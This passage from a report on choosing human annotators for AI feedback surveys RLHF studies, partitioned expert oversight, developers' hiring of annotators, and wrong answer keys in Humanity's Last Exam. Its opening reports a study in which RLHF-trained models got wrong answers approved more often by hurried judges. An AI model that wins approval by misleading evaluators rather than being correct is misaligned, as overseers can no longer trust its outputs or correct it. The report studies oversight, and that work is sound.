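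Judges with relevant skills can still approve wrong answers, especially when they are in a hurry. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF, giving people between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long texts, and the people judging programs had experience with the programming language. After RLHF, people approved the models' answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and 18 for the programs.

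A developer who measured progress by these judges' approval would have concluded that the models had improved. The judges lacked time as well as knowledge. Known test cases could show that a program was wrong, and the text contained the evidence for each answer, but checking took time. It is unclear whether top experts would have been harder to mislead in the same few minutes. The chess experiments suggest that the very best players lose less accuracy when they judge quickly, but those players knew the game thoroughly, and the positions did not come from a model trained to win their approval.

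### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, so no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only whether the answer falls within their own field. For example, a patient's illness might affect the heart, lungs, kidneys or nerves. For each case, the software picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the illness belongs to their field. A cardiologist who says no has ruled out one answer without having to know the right one.

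These partial verdicts are enough to estimate how accurate an AI is. A wrong AI has picked one of three wrong answers, and a specialist who rules out a wrong answer at random will hit the AI's choice a third of the time. Each mistake caught in this way therefore stands for three. If there are K options, and the AI avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of cases, its estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

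An AI that avoids the ruled-out diagnosis 95 percent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85 percent.

The estimate from rejections is right on average but less precise than one from the same number of full answers. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections, where K is the number of options and A is accuracy. At 85 percent accuracy, that is about 3.4 times as many with four options and 10.4 times as many with ten. Collecting rejections can still be worthwhile if a full answer would require several specialists to confer.

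This method depends almost entirely on deep knowledge, and the specialist doesn't have to explain anything. It is also sensitive to mistakes. Suppose each specialist wrongly says no to one in ten of the cases that do belong to the field. The AI then seems to have chosen a ruled-out answer when it was right, and because every such case counts three times, the estimate falls from 85 to about 77 percent. To say that no heart disease could explain a set of symptoms, a doctor has to know the rare heart diseases as well as the common ones. The task therefore suits a top expert better than an intermediate, even though each answer is only a yes or a no.

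Yin and colleagues report that the method gave accurate estimates on finance and medical tests, and that the estimates could guide the automatic design of better AI systems. Both uses need questions with a fixed list of possible answers, so the formula doesn't apply when a cardiologist rejects one part of a long treatment plan.

### Breaking a request into small choices

A non-expert may also struggle to tell a model what to do. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who want a website but do not know how to specify one. Its system divides the request into a tree of topics, such as page layout or user accounts, and asks the user to choose or rank a few options for each. Users can also answer that they don't care or don't know. After each topic, the system summarizes the user's preferences and revises the remaining questions. At the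 end, a model writes a requirements document from all the answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 cases based on real websites, scoring each document by the share of the intended requirements it met. The average score with GPT-5 was 67.0 percent, compared with 50.3 percent after an ordinary conversation and 48.1 percent with a coding tool that asked no questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average was 55.4 percent, up from 35.9 percent after a conversation, which is the 54 percent relative improvement the paper highlights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.8 percent, only about two points above the coding tool built on it. Even the GPT-5 documents missed a third of the intended requirements on average, though Zhou and colleagues describe the documents as expert-level.

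The system drew out users' knowledge much as a good interviewer does in knowledge elicitation. It asked about the things a web developer would ask about, and users described what they wanted, which they knew better than any developer. Users could also defer to the model on a technical decision by answering "I don't know".

However, most of the "users" were simulated by a language model that had the full list of intended requirements. Another language model did most of the scoring, so the scores are subject to the limits that automated judges showed in comparisons with deep experts. The researchers checked the simulation against real users' conversations, and scores also rose with the number of questions when people took part. But someone with only a vague idea of a recipe-sharing site may have no settled preferences for the questions to uncover, and could end up choosing whichever option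 the system describes most attractively.

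## What AI developers do in practice

AI companies buy far more human feedback than any academic experiment could, and they see how their models turn out. Their choice of annotators is therefore some evidence of whose feedback works, although they publish little about their reasons.

### Two early choices

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic described nearly opposite methods of picking annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the annotation firm Scale AI for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates took a screening test. According to Coyne, the researchers set a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with their own labels and also graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts.

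The annotators OpenAI selected with a screening test agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for a second group hired from the same suppliers without the test. Screening may still have given OpenAI the people it wanted, who judged as its researchers did and noticed harmful content.

OpenAI also told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so labels didn't mean the same thing in both. It dropped a question about whether an answer was potentially harmful, because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer.

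Anthropic selected crowdworkers by how well they wrote. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers identified the roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers who had produced about 80 percent of their data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were the most sophisticated and varied. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easy to check. They let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not remove anyone for disagreeing. They later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time.

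Under the (2p − 1)² rule, each of those labels would be worth 0.07 if the researchers were always right, compared with 0.25 for a label from someone who just met OpenAI's cutoff. But researchers make mistakes too, and in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries they agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time. A better reason to doubt Anthropic's workers is that they often preferred answers with broken web links, an error anyone could have found by clicking.

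Neither company reports choosing annotators for their subject knowledge, and neither trained separate models on feedback from each kind of annotator. The two papers therefore can't show which method was better or how top experts compare with intermediates.

The form annotators fill in can matter as much as who fills it in. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, both by choosing the better answer and by rating each answer separately from 1 to 5. Two annotators made the same choice on 59 percent of pairs. An annotator's ratings implied the same preference as their own choice only 60 percent of the time. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a company with detailed guidelines would probably get more consistent results.

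### The turn to specialists

By 2025 some developers were openly replacing generalists with people with credentials. In September, Business Insider reported that xAI, the maker of Grok, had laid off about 500 general annotators, roughly a third of its annotation team, while promising to expand its team of specialists tenfold. In October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. Some participants were still business-school students, and the project was meant to automate work that banks give to junior staff. Many of the people the industry calls specialists would count as deliberate intermediates in this report.

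Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), researchers at Meta, recruited experts in mathematics and 30 college subjects through the firm Surge AI for *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of reward models that judge answers about images. They offered $250 an hour, about eight times what Hwang and colleagues paid their annotators, most of whom had doctorates. The work was different, but a gap that wide suggests that annotators' pay depends on a good deal besides skill.

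The experts caught flawed reasoning that a program checking only final answers would have rewarded. On the knowledge and mathematics questions, Yasunaga and colleagues showed them only solutions that ended in the right answer, then discarded 40 percent of these because the experts judged the reasoning flawed.

The experts were paid $250 an hour but still needed better instructions. In pilot rounds, some marked answers down over details nobody could verify, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told everyone to look for major errors and major omissions, and the share of correctness verdicts on which all three annotators agreed rose from 61 to 75 percent.

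If the annotators were equally accurate and their errors were independent, those agreement rates would correspond to individual accuracies of about 85 and 91 percent. That increase would make each label nearly 40 percent more valuable without any need to hire better annotators. The real gain may be smaller, because people who ignore minor errors will agree more often, even about answers that contain such errors.

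### Who supplies them

Developers mostly reach annotators through intermediary firms, and their choice of firm can have little to do with the quality of the labels. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49 percent of Scale AI. Reuters then reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year but now planned to stop using it. Google was concerned that a competitor would partly own a supplier that knew what Google was working on, so the decision was not a judgment of the annotators' work.

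### How much of the feedback still comes from people

No leading developer seems to publish what share of its feedback comes from people. Software can check much of the work in mathematics and code. For other questions, many developers have a language model compare answers. Coyne notes that this is much cheaper than human feedback and that early studies found it worked about as well.

One open project gives an idea of the proportions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million pairs of answers to train reward models. People took part only in the stage that covered the first million or so, and language models supplied many of the labels even there. The procedure has four main steps:

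1. People label a small "gold" set. They may consult search engines and language models, but must make the final judgment themselves.
2. The current reward model judges the gold pairs, which shows where it is weak.
3. For each gold pair, the software fetches similar unlabeled pairs. It fetches eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, four if it was right with 60 percent confidence, and one if it was right with 90 percent confidence.
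4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs as examples to follow.

The reward model then trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats. For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, models do all the filtering and labeling.

This arrangement makes a few human labels very influential. Suppose a person wrongly marks draft A, which denies that ibuprofen and lisinopril affect each other, as the better answer. A reward model that correctly prefers draft B then appears wrong, so the software fetches eight similar pairs, and the language models that label them may receive the wrong verdict as an example. Labels with this much influence probably justify paying a top expert, or at least getting a second opinion. Liu and colleagues did not compare gold sets from people of different skill levels.

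### Wrong answers in an exam written by experts

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI recruited experts to write Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) but checked their work too little. The 2,500-question test was meant to be harder than anything models could then do. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper, nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

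Every question in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came with an answer and a written rationale, and reviewers with graduate degrees read the submissions. But reviewers did not have to verify a rationale fully if that would take more than five minutes, and few people can check a research-level calculation in that time.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the answers, The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked how long a pharmacist may keep using a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse found that the pharmacy standard allowed an hour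 for vials but required an ampule's contents to be used immediately, and an outside expert agreed.

The exam's makers ran their own audits, and in 2026 a team at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*).

| Reviewer | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published evidence contradicts about 29% of answers |
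| Phan and colleagues | Public set, estimated from samples | Experts dispute 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts dispute about 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 repaired, 689 undecided |

The 18 and 25 percent figures come from the same reviews, so the rule for counting a dispute explains part of the gap between FutureHouse's estimate and that of the exam's makers. Both also had an interest in the result, since FutureHouse builds tools for checking such claims and Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, sells expert annotation.

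Zhai and colleagues' figures look the worst, but not all of their 1,143 repairs were to wrong answers, since their list of defects also includes notation errors and faulty rationales. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so some questions remain undecided because they fell outside those subjects. The rise in models' scores on the revised exam is a better clue to how many questions had wrong wording or answers. Scores rose 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and 30 to 40 points on those questions. If scores changed only on those questions, they made up between 18 and 33 percent of the total.

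The exam's errors don't show that experts get a fifth of their answers wrong, because the selection process favored questions with wrong answer keys. A question entered the exam only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong if the key is wrong. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 got past the models. If 3 percent of the attempts had a wrong key, and the models failed all of those, questions with wrong keys would make up 16 percent of those that reached human reviewers. The filter could therefore have turned an ordinary error rate into a high one, which made the five-minute limit more harmful. Developers who keep only the items on which a model and a human disagree will concentrate human errors in the same way.

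The corrections came in several rounds. The organizers paid a bounty for errors that the public reported, and they had students solve samples of the questions in full. Reviewers are usually at least as qualified as the writers they check, but these students were less qualified than many of the question writers and were useful because they had time to do the work. The published figures don't show how many errors the students found. Scale AI also replaced some of the questions it removed with others from a reserve pool.

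Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. The best model in the original tests scored about 8 percent, so it would have missed most questions even with a correct key. A model that scored 75 percent would miss only a quarter of the questions, and if 15.4 percent of the key's answers were still wrong, those errors could account for more than half of its misses.

### Review in tiers

Zhai and colleagues document the clearest example of tiered review by a developer, Alibaba, which used it to repair test questions rather than collect training feedback. Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and rationale and wrote short notes. Several AI models then attempted the question eight times, and software compared their answers with the official one. Alibaba's own experts read all of this and decided whether the question could be kept.

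Two outside teams independently repaired each question that needed it, fixing the problem first, then the solution, then the answer. The in-house experts then chose one version or combined the two, making as few changes as possible. If they could not settle a question, they labeled the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

A developer could collect feedback this way, with intermediates in the first tier and top experts in the last. But Zhai and colleagues do not say that their in-house experts were more skilled than the outside ones. The last tier's advantage may have come from seeing everyone else's work. The rise in scores is also harder to interpret because reviewers who see the models' answers may lean toward them when they rewrite a question.

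Alibaba's process accepted a question only if both its wording and its answer passed review, even when nobody had disputed it. This could catch mistakes that the expert would never see in a system that forwards only disputed items.

### Reading developers' hiring decisions

Developers rarely give enough detail for outsiders to learn from their choices. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), for example, Anthropic lists data-labeling services and paid contractors among its sources of training data but does not say how it compared people of different skill. Coyne finds that technical reports often justify such choices only in part or not at all. Even in the frank early papers, developers give convenience as a reason alongside results. Bai and colleagues, for instance, checked workers' writing partly because it was easier than checking their judgments.

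Marketing gives companies another reason to prefer impressive credentials, because "written by PhDs" is much easier to put in an announcement than "written by careful graduates and checked twice". Scale AI advertised HLE's questions as "aimed at world-class expert levels", a description that fit many of the contributors but did not cover the five-minute reviews.

Still, companies that keep paying experts $150 or $250 an hour probably see some benefit in their own tests, and xAI may have had similar results when it laid off its generalists. It may also have found that models could now do the generalists' work. In that case, it laid them off because ordinary labels had become less valuable, not because it had learned something about experts.
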